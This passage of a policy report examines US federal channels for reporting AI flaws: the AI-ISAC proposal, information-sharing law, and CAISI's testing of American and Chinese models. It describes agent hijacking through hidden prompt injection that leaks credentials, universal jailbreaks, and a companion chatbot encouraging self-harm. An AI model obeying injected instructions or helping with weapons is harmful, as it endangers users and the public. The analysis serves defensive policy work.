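Report A fits both the order and the Plan. If a federal laboratory had installed the poisoned package, it could track the compromise and share the package's fingerprint and the address of the server that received the stolen keys. Other agencies could search their networks for both, and CISA could warn companies. The attacker steals keys and does not alter the model's training, so this is not data poisoning, despite the similar name. It still belongs in an existing vulnerability process.

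Report B also fits, since the hidden instruction causes credentials to leak. The revised response playbooks would help if the mailbox belonged to a federal employee. Resetting the password would stop the immediate theft, but someone who understood the assistant would also need to limit what it could send and to whom.

The order does not resolve the existing disagreement over whether a safeguard is a security control, so agencies could handle the jailbreak in Report C differently. An agency that considers safeguards to be security controls could track the jailbreak and tell the developer, while another could choose not to track it and still comply with the order. A university student who found the same jailbreak at the hackathon would be doing what the organizers had asked.

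Report D does not fit the vulnerability clause or any of the four recommendations. The family could complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In the Plan, the White House recommended reviewing FTC investigations that began under Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". This recommendation would not stop the FTC from taking the family's complaint, but it gave the agency little encouragement to pursue new theories about harm from chatbots.

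### How analysts received the Plan

Security specialists mostly welcomed these parts of the Plan. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the White House for treating cybersecurity as a foundation for AI development rather than a compliance exercise. It highlighted the AI-ISAC and the changes to CISA's playbooks. It warned that the main difficulty would be carrying out the recommendations and adapting them as threats changed.

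Shaun Ee of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, hoped that early attention to security would keep AI from repeating the history of traditional software, whose makers spent years putting features first. Ee's colleague Christopher Covino welcomed DHS taking on the guidance for companies. Their comments support treating many AI flaws as security problems, but they don't show that security channels can handle every kind of flaw.

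ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, read the incident response recommendations more broadly, as preparation for "AI failures before they happen". If this reading is right, the agencies would need procedures for failures that begin without an attack, which the amended order does not clearly require. ARI also worried that the Plan could politicize AI governance, for instance by letting the White House budget office limit states' AI funding based on their regulations.

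In November 2025, the national security think tank CNAS called the Plan an "ambitious foundation" but argued that the government still needed to get better at detecting AI risks, adapting its policies and responding to incidents (CNAS, 2025). Better detection would depend partly on incoming reports, the part of the system these recommendations did least to develop.

### What agencies had done by December 2026

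The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the Plan. It judged that, as of August 27, 2026, the administration had produced a finished public output for seven, partly carried out 54, and was working on nine. The Wilson Center could not verify the status of the other 33 from public information. The paper's discussion does not individually assess the recommendations on sharing AI flaws.

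The Wilson Center found the most progress on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document. By that standard, the DHS guidance and the revised playbooks should have been among the easier tasks, but the public results are limited.

| Recommendation | Publicly known result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **DHS guidance for companies** | Related advice from CISA, but no document clearly identified as this guidance |
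| **Sharing of agencies' known AI vulnerabilities** | No confirmed process specific to AI |
| **AI in CISA's response playbooks** | No confirmed revision |
| **Responsible sharing under Executive Order 14306** | No public account of the results |
| **AI in incident response standards** | A NIST workshop, plans for two sets of guidance, and joint guidance on AI agents |
| **Academic hackathon** | No confirmed event |

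CISA's May 2026 advice on adopting AI agents partly matches the recommendation for DHS guidance, since CISA is part of DHS. A newer CISA alert matches it only on Cybersecurity Dive's broader reading of the recommendation. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reported that CISA warned on November 30 about tools that use AI agents to carry out cyberattacks. CISA said the tools let attackers work faster and reach more targets but exploit the same vulnerabilities as before. Following the alert's advice may make an organization safer from these attackers without fixing any flaw in its own AI.

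Sharing also seems to have remained a problem. In GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and GAO listed better sharing of cyber threat information among its 16 policy options. The study is mostly about using AI in attack and defense, so it is only indirect evidence about reports of AI flaws.

NIST made the most visible progress, and its plans went beyond cybersecurity. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incident response, partly to discuss incidents outside cybersecurity. There it presented plans for two projects with CAISI. One would update existing cybersecurity practices to address attacks on AI. The other would recommend ways to respond to AI misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm, especially to national security and public safety.

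NIST's examples of malfunction include hallucinations, failures in critical infrastructure, and chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm. Report D closely fits the last example. CISA had excluded this kind of harm from its playbook in January 2025, but NIST, under Trump, planned to write advice on it. The emphasis on national security and public safety could still make individual cases a lower priority.

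There is a good argument for covering malfunctions. In slides for NIST, In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warned that few organizations are prepared to respond to AI failures. In one of its practice scenarios, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that checks whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is a deepfake. Such a tool can misjudge a video without anyone attacking it, and a response team that had prepared only for intrusions would have little guidance.

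Advice on responding to an incident may not provide a place to report it. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as formally notifying a designated government body. The Action Plan's flaw-sharing recommendations do not designate one for cases like Report D. Even a chatbot company that followed future NIST advice perfectly might investigate the user's death and change the model without any federal agency learning of it.

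The joint guidance of October 2026 does ask companies to notify the government, but about control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish these from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. An agent that made unauthorized payments could cause a control incident without breaking into anything. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker directs, such as those resulting from a prompt injection, so Report B would not qualify. The guidance also focuses on agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, so it poorly fits the companion chatbot in Report D.

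The guidance recommends that companies set up channels for outsiders to report control incidents that affect them. This goes further than the Action Plan's recommendations on sharing flaws, but the guidance is voluntary and the reports would go to the company.

According to the Wilson Center, the administration imposed a temporary export control in June 2026 after some of Anthropic's partners reported jailbreaking methods that undermined the company's controls. The export control limited access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system for people who were not "US persons". Officials evidently considered a jailbreak of a powerful model a national security matter, whether or not it met the definition of a software vulnerability. The Wilson Center does not describe how the partners' findings reached the government, and a researcher without such a partnership would still have had no clear federal office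 to write to.

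## The proposed AI information sharing and analysis center

Besides its four recommendations on AI vulnerabilities, the AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Of the Plan's ideas, this was the most likely to give companies a new place to report AI flaws. As of early December 2026, more than sixteen months later, the center does not appear to exist. DHS has not announced a launch date, members or staff.

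### A one-sentence mandate

The White House described the AI-ISAC in one sentence. DHS would lead it with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its purpose as promoting "sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors".

The center would share information with critical infrastructure sectors such as energy, water and healthcare. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported in August that the government recognizes 16 such sectors and that AI is not one of them. Many AI developers could presumably take part as members of the information technology sector. But the sentence proposing the center doesn't mention developers, and a strict reading would make the center a service for hospitals and power companies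 that use AI. Cybersecurity Dive expects developers to have a larger role, exchanging threat information and briefing the government on their findings.

"AI-security threat information" could mean information about threats to AI systems or about threats that come from AI. Cybersecurity Dive lists phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models as likely subjects, and only the vulnerabilities are AI flaws. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes a center that would watch for "AI-linked cybersecurity threats" and is also expected to carry reports of vulnerabilities and incidents in AI systems.

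All of these readings are about security, so a hiring model that penalizes women would be out of scope unless somebody had tampered with it. The White House thus proposed roughly the same limits that CISA had set in its playbook.

### A center for a technology, led by the government

The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A bank that joined would presumably stay in the financial industry's center and might get two warnings about the same attack.

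Government leadership could set the AI-ISAC apart from other ISACs more than its focus on AI would. Members of an ordinary ISAC can warn each other without telling a federal agency. If DHS ran the AI-ISAC, a developer would have to assume that officials would see whatever it sent. CAISI, one of the collaborators, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. A developer deciding whether to tell a government-led center about a jailbreak of its own model might consider the June 2026 export control on Anthropic's system.

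DHS could pay a nonprofit to run the center, as it did for years with the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments.

### What has happened since July 2025

Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, gave the fullest public account of the center's progress on February 3, 2026. At an event held by a technology trade group, he said the administration was committed to fostering information sharing with the AI industry. He told reporters afterward that a "pre-decisional memo" on the center was still circulating among the agencies. He said the memo contained a couple of options and that there was no timeline.

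Andersen said the government was taking time to avoid duplicating what private companies might already be doing and to find the right balance between government and industry leadership. Andersen also wanted to avoid a result that would lead the industry to create "a separate, parallel group" later. The search for a balance suggests that officials had not settled who would run the center, although the Action Plan had put DHS in charge.

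Little news about the AI-ISAC followed. In July, the newest story on CyberScoop's page for it was still the report on Andersen's February remarks. In May, Senator Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked DHS how it would share information about vulnerabilities found by advanced AI with state and local governments. His letter, published by Senate Democrats (2026), discussed the MS-ISAC at length but not the AI-ISAC. From May onward, the administration's public work on sharing went into other bodies, including a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the White House announced on July 14, according to ASHE, a professional society for hospital engineers.

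DHS may not have dropped the idea. Interagency memos can circulate for a long time without public notice, and officials may have folded some of the center's intended work into the clearinghouse. But a company that discovers an attack on its AI system today cannot report it to the AI-ISAC.

### The case for using the existing centers

The strongest public objection came from the Information Technology ISAC (IT-ISAC), whose members include technology companies. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC welcomed the government's interest in sharing more intelligence but said this did not require a new center.

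IT-ISAC mainly argues that AI is one of many tools an attacker can use. Criminals also use phishing and custom malware, and neither has its own ISAC. Existing ISACs look at all the threats to their members and help them decide which to deal with first. A center that studies only AI would be poorly placed to help a hospital's security team choose, for example, between patching an old server and preparing for AI-written emails.

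IT-ISAC also argues that the existing channels work. It discusses AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups, and the ISACs exchange intelligence through their national council. The government can already tell the ISACs about any AI threat it knows of. Each sector's center also knows how a threat would affect its members, so it can adapt the advice.

IT-ISAC has a stake in the outcome, since a new center might compete with it for members and federal attention. Its argument is still convincing for attacks that use AI against ordinary systems. A bank defends its payroll software against an AI-written phishing email in much the same way as against one written by a person.

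The argument is weaker for flaws in AI systems. IT-ISAC writes almost entirely about "AI-driven" threats and doesn't discuss who should warn a hospital, a bank and a power company that the AI assistant they all use follows instructions hidden in emails. Each of their ISACs could pass the warning on, but someone would first have to recognize that the three organizations had the same problem and work out which settings or permissions would reduce the danger.

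### The case for a separate center

ARI supplies much of the argument for treating AI separately, although it proposes a new critical infrastructure sector, not specifically the AI-ISAC. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) argues that AI systems face attacks that exploit differences between AI and ordinary software. For example, attackers can poison training data or copy a proprietary model by training another on its answers, which is known as distillation.

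ARI's second reason is that many products depend on models built by a handful of companies, so a flaw in one model can spread to products in several industries at once. ARI notes that the government declined to create a separate sector for the bioeconomy in 2024, partly because officials thought its risks were too similar to those in other sectors. It argues that AI's risks are different enough, and that no existing agency has authority over the whole problem.

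If the President made AI a critical infrastructure sector, one agency would take the lead on AI risks and work with the industry on common standards. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told Johnson that CISA was the best choice because it already manages eight sectors and deals with problems that cross industries. ARI also wants a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure to cover AI companies. Reporting would then be mandatory, whereas ISAC membership is voluntary, but it would also be limited to cyber incidents.

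Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that the government would probably treat the most advanced models as critical infrastructure one day, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. Putting them in the information technology sector would strengthen IT-ISAC's case. Hayden also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should lead on AI security.

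A group for AI developers within the IT-ISAC would avoid the cost of a new organization and might provide most of the same benefits. It could study how a flaw in one model affects different products, then send warnings through the centers that hospitals and banks already use. However, AI developers would be only part of a membership with many other concerns, and CAISI, whose staff test the most advanced models, would have no formal role unless the IT-ISAC gave it one.

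### Proposals to include safety incidents

Other industry proposals go beyond the kinds of threats named in the AI-ISAC's mandate. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI developers, published a brief in May on how information about advanced AI should be shared. It covers biological and cyber misuse, as well as AI systems that act on their own or escape their operators' control. The Forum wants people who can act on a problem to hear about it in time, and cites aviation and nuclear energy as industries with useful experience.

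The Forum's approach would suit jailbreaks better than the AI-ISAC's mandate does, because under it misuse is a reason to share information even when no one has breached a computer system. But the Forum concentrates on the risks of the most advanced models, so a chatbot that worsens one user's eating disorder would not fit easily within its scope.

In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 100 members, proposed its own reporting system. According to Channel Dive, the Shared AI Findings Exchange would collect information about security incidents involving AI, tell the affected organizations, look for patterns and publish recommendations. The alliance designed it mainly for AI agents, hoping to prevent "rogue models" from causing harm. Members would have to share information by set deadlines, including 72 hours for some notices to customers.

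This looks a lot like the parallel group that Andersen had hoped to avoid six months earlier. It was only a proposal, and the Linux Foundation, one of the alliance's lead members, was asking for comments. But if DHS opens an AI-ISAC, it may have to either persuade companies to report the same incident twice or agree to divide the work with the exchange.

DHS could borrow from both proposals by letting the AI-ISAC accept reports of misuse and of AI agents that act against instructions. The center would then need staff who could assess reports of more than breaches, and companies would need to know whether the law protected the information they sent.

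### The 2015 Act's lapses and extensions

The 2015 Act is the main legal protection for companies that would share information through the AI-ISAC. It limits lawsuits and exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat information, which would help in a center where competing AI developers are members. The Act first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods.

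A funding bill later that autumn revived the Act until January 30, 2026, and another extension moved its expiry to September 30, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank (FDD, 2026). The blog post *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts a second lapse, presumably a short one between those two extensions. On September 2, four weeks before the Act was due to expire, Public Law 119-103 moved the date to December 11, 2026, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives the same new date.

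The Act is therefore in force in early December, but only for a few more days unless Congress extends it again. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reported that 35 industry groups were pressing Congress to extend the protections through 2035. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, wrote that the groups wanted the extension included in the annual defense bill.

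Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal of the law include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The dispute is not about AI, but it would still affect an AI-ISAC, because a company's lawyers would have trouble approving a permanent sharing agreement that relied on a law due to expire in a few weeks.

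Companies can still legally share information during a lapse, and the Act continues to protect what they shared before it expired. But new warnings carry more legal risk. If a developer learned during a lapse that attackers were stealing credentials through its assistant, it could still warn its competitors, but its lawyers might first want to check the warning for anything a customer could use in court.

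Even a permanent renewal would not extend the Act to harmful model behavior. On November 12, the White House's AI task force discussed ways to encourage infrastructure operators to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes's summary of a Reuters report. The task force adopted no new protection.

### ANCHOR-CI and the dispute over its legal protection

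Companies had also lost the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which for nearly two decades let infrastructure operators discuss threats with federal officials in closed meetings. DHS ended it in March 2025, according to CISA's *CIPAC Frequently Asked Questions*. Some sectors then became more guarded. The oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored legal protections, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026).

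On July 1, 2026, DHS established a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages it and approves the members of its councils. A council can cover a single sector, an industry that spans several sectors, a region, or a threat that affects many sectors at once. DHS set up ANCHOR-CI for two years and can renew it. Its councils mainly advise the government and discuss plans with it, so it is no substitute for the AI-ISAC. But *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop opinion article by a former CISA official, suggests that CISA could create a council on AI threats.

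People disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI offers less legal protection than CIPAC did. Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections and that industry centers complained about the omission. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) called those protections one of CIPAC's most important features. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC, the healthcare industry's center, said executives had relied on them when speaking frankly about sensitive vulnerabilities. But FDD says ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

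The official notices partly support FDD. In its *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023), DHS says it exempted CIPAC from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires such groups to hold public meetings and keep public records. DHS gave ANCHOR-CI the same exemption, according to the notice quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

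That exemption keeps a meeting private, but it does not prevent lawsuits or, as the former CISA official points out, block requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The industry centers may be referring more to the confidence CIPAC gave their members than to an immunity that DHS removed. Either way, a developer that wanted protection from lawsuits would have to rely on the 2015 Act.

### Whether DHS could run the center

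DHS's treatment of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) gives companies a reason to be cautious about relying on the department. DHS designated the center in 2010 as the main source of cyber threat intelligence for state and local governments, and the center also monitors their networks around the clock. According to Schumer's letter, DHS suspended the center's congressionally mandated funding in 2025 because it wanted to move to a "new model" of support.

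Schumer is a political opponent of the administration, but the loss of funding is not in dispute. If DHS paid for the AI-ISAC, it could later withdraw that money too. Membership fees would make the center more independent of DHS, but small water companies and rural hospitals might not be able to afford them. These organizations are also the least likely to employ anyone who understands attacks on AI.

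CISA has less capacity than when it wrote its AI playbook. It lost roughly a third of its employees during 2025, and Andersen said in February 2026 that it was working with DHS to hire more. According to Schumer, as of May the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed director in Trump's second term, and the President had no nominee. An acting chief still led the agency in September, when *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) described its hiring plans.

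The acting chief wanted people who could "pivot from day to day" between subjects. Generalists would suit a center that serves every sector, but the AI-ISAC would also need analysts who could tell whether a model's strange answer was a sign of an attack. CAISI could lend some of that expertise. The vacancy does not by itself prevent DHS from opening the center, since an acting chief can sign agreements and hire people, but it makes it harder for the agency to win an argument with other departments over who should lead.

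### How the four sample reports would fare

Because the center does not exist, any description of its rules is a guess. The mandate and officials' remarks give some indication of what would happen if it opened as described.

**Report A**, the poisoned software package, would fit easily within the center's scope, and the center could warn other companies within hours. The IT-ISAC or CISA could already do this, so Report A is a weak reason to create the center.

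Report B is a better case for the center, because the assistant that leaked credentials might be in use at hospitals, banks and utilities, and a center devoted to AI could alert all of them. But an outside researcher who found the flaw would probably have to report it to the vendor first, because ISACs normally serve their members.

The nerve agent jailbreak in **Report C** might count as a threat, but the intended recipients could do little with it, since a water company cannot repair another company's model. Other AI developers could test their own models for the same weakness, so the report would be useful if the center included developers as members and counted misuse as a security problem. The mandate does not specify whether it would do either, and the 2015 Act might not protect the developer that shared the jailbreak.

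**Report D** could not be shared through the center. The user's family could not join, and the company that made the companion chatbot would have no security threat to report. If its engineers discovered that the chatbot's safeguards weakened over weeks of conversation and wanted to warn competitors whose products might do the same, they would have to do so outside the AI-ISAC and without the protection of the 2015 Act.

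## Federal testing of models and private reports to developers

The JCDC and the planned AI-ISAC rely on companies to report problems to them, while staff at AISI and its successor, CAISI, test AI models for flaws and tell the developers what they find. Few companies take part, but this testing has produced the best-documented cases of federal staff finding an AI flaw and a developer fixing it.

### The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

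AISI announced its first agreements with AI developers in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic would each give the institute access to major new models before and after release. AISI and the companies would study how to measure the models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. AISI also planned to work with its British counterpart, now called the UK AI Security Institute, to suggest safety improvements.

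Under agreements with developers, government staff tested the developers' models and reported the results to them. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, required developers to send the results of their own tests to the Commerce Department. Because the agreements were voluntary, they could continue after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

AISI made some of its early results public. NIST lists pre-deployment tests that AISI ran with the UK institute. AISI also published tests of how well AI agents built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted hijacking, the kind of prompt injection in Report B. NIST says the agents worked in simulated settings, including an office and a bank.

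### A new name and a narrower mission

In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that AISI would become CAISI. Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

Much of the work stayed the same. The center would remain in NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, write guidance on AI security and test models for abilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which still covers a jailbreak that yields instructions for a nerve agent.

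CAISI's mission statement no longer mentions safety. AISI's 2024 announcement referred to "safety risks" and to research across a range of risk areas, which left room for harms unrelated to national security. Under the new statement, CAISI is instead to look for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI models, assess how widely people use those models, and help guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

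Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's post for the advocacy group ARI, described the center as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competition. Testing for jailbreaks and security flaws continued, which fits MacKenzie's view, but the broader language about safety disappeared, which fits Carvao's. AISI's draft guidance, however, had already left out accidental harms like the one in Report D.

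### Flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products

On September 12, 2025, both companies published accounts of government testers' findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the more detailed. In July, CAISI began a new kind of collaboration with the company to test the security of ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer to carry out tasks for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

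CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's defenses made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. They then combined conventional software flaws with agent hijacking, and the attack worked about half the time. They immediately reported the problem to OpenAI, which fixed it within one business day. A software analyst who saw only the conventional flaws might have given them a low priority, so the case supports having people who understand both kinds of weakness on the same team.

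The UK institute instead tested OpenAI's safeguards against using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. Starting in May 2025, it met with OpenAI about once a week and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing product settings, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of the filters that screen conversations.

OpenAI calls these private reports "vulnerability reports", although many concerned ways around rules on what a model may help with. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers excludes such jailbreaks, so they would not have entered the public CVE catalog. The private channel handled them without anyone having to decide whether a safeguard is a security control.

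The other account, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), is about filters that the company uses to detect and block jailbreaks. CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. Some involved prompt injection, and others involved universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but it restructured its safeguards to fix one of them because a patch would have left similar attacks open.

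Anthropic does not say how quickly it made each fix. It mostly credits the two institutes together, so it is hard to tell what CAISI found on its own. It says the testers could find so much because they had versions of the models with no safeguards, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the filters' scores as they tried each attack. In critical periods they were in contact with the company every day.

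The companies chose what to disclose, and both had an interest in showing that their products had become safer. CAISI could have published an independent account, but its notice two weeks later, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (NIST, 2025), was three short paragraphs long and referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

### The public evaluation of DeepSeek

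CAISI treated the Chinese developer DeepSeek very differently. On September 30, 2025, it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It compared them on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies.

Two of the results concern flaws that could appear in a vulnerability report. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. In the hijacking tests, agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents based on leading American models. In simulations,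 hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

The gap is large, but the 8% figure comes from a widely known technique that a careful developer would have prepared for, so it does not show that American models were nearly impossible to jailbreak. Expert testers with inside access had found universal jailbreaks against both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards that same year.

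Lutnick used the release to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", and credited Trump's AI Action Plan, which had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The announcement's political purpose is a reason to read it carefully, although it doesn't make the measurements wrong. The announcement also helped the warning reach people who choose software. Within two days, Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the models were more vulnerable than some American rivals.

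### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published at least four more evaluations of Chinese models by the end of July 2026, but two of them contain no results on jailbreaks or hijacking. The evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking covered the model's abilities, its adoption, and how often its answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. CAISI (2026) evaluated the abilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

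The July 2026 evaluations covered safeguards again. The more detailed one, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), examines a model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI gave the model 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them in both cases. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. But the model never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known software flaws, with no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

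These mixed results suggest that CAISI was not just looking for faults in Chinese products. CAISI disclosed that it tested the American models with the developers' outside filters switched on, as customers get them, and GLM-5.2 without any added filters, as someone running a downloaded copy would have it. The safeguard results therefore compare the products as people use them and can't show which model would refuse more without outside filters. Anyone with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 can also remove its refusals altogether, so the tests measure only how easily a person could misuse it through prompts.

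The other July evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The strongest American models, which the testers ran with their filters off, averaged 28.5. The two institutes published the assessment on July 23, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights.

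| Published | Chinese models | Findings on jailbreaks, hijacking or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | None |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Resisted public hijacking attacks, but helped build exploits |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber work |

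### More agreements and less publication

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding them to the developers that receive its findings privately. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, said CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to match its new instructions. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

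Under these agreements, people other than the developer may also learn of a flaw. Specialists from other agencies can take part in evaluations and give feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A June 2026 order on access to models before their release added to this testing.

In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 evaluations came out the following month, so any ban either did not cover those models or allowed exceptions.

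By late October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the administration's preferred term for AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had started asking why.

The center has still released work on methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described a test to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked on November 24 for public comments on a draft about evaluation. But CAISSI does not appear to have published an evaluation of a named model since its evaluation of Kimi K3.

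### Why partners got privacy and Chinese developers got publicity

CAISI reported flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic privately but announced the weaknesses of Chinese models publicly. The nature of the findings partly explains the difference. The ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities were new, specific and exploitable until OpenAI fixed them. An attacker could learn from DeepSeek's score of 94% with a common jailbreak that its safeguards are weak, but would not learn a new attack.

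Open weights are another reason to publish findings. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent on its own servers without its customers having to do anything, but DeepSeek and Z.ai cannot recall the copies of their models that people have downloaded. A hospital running one of those copies needs a warning so that it can limit what the model can access.

These reasons do not fully explain the pattern. CAISI could publish comparable scores for each partner's products after giving the company time to make fixes. It has occasionally published unflattering results about American models. For example, NIST reported three instances in which GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge by finding the answer online, and one in which o3 did. The DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 evaluations also include public scores for American models, but mainly to show where the Chinese models fall short of them.

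The rest of the explanation is probably political and practical. The Commerce Department told CAISI to assess adversaries' AI and to serve as the American industry's main contact in government. CAISI needs American developers' cooperation to test their unreleased models, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The announcements about the Chinese models do not mention giving the developers a chance to fix the problems first.

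### How the four sample reports would fare

This route suits **Report B** best. CAISI has measured whether hijacked agents give away credentials, and its finding on ChatGPT Agent involved a similar weakness. CAISI staff would tell the company if they found the flaw in a partner's email assistant, but they might publish a score if they found it in a Chinese model.

**Report C** also fits, because the Commerce Department names chemical weapons among CAISI's subjects. CISA's playbook is less clear on whether such a report fits. CAISI's testers look for jailbreaks even when no computer system has been breached, because a model's help with a weapon could threaten national security. The published safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 covered cyberattacks and biology but not chemistry, so they could have missed the nerve agent jailbreak.

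Ordinary software channels would mostly handle the poisoned package in **Report A**. CAISI tests models and the products built on them, so it would come across the package only if the package affected a model or product being tested.

**Report D** falls outside the mission that the Commerce Department wrote for CAISI. CAISI has the technical means to test for this kind of flaw, since it already tests how models behave when nobody attacks them. It asked DeepSeek's models questions and found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Testers could use a similar method on a companion chatbot by playing a depressed user for several weeks and recording its replies about food. CAISI counts misleading answers as a flaw when they may serve a foreign government, but it has no comparable public program for answers that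 endanger a user's health. NIST and CAISI plan to give advice on malfunctions, including chatbots that encourage self-harm, but that advice would not require CAISI to test for such behavior.

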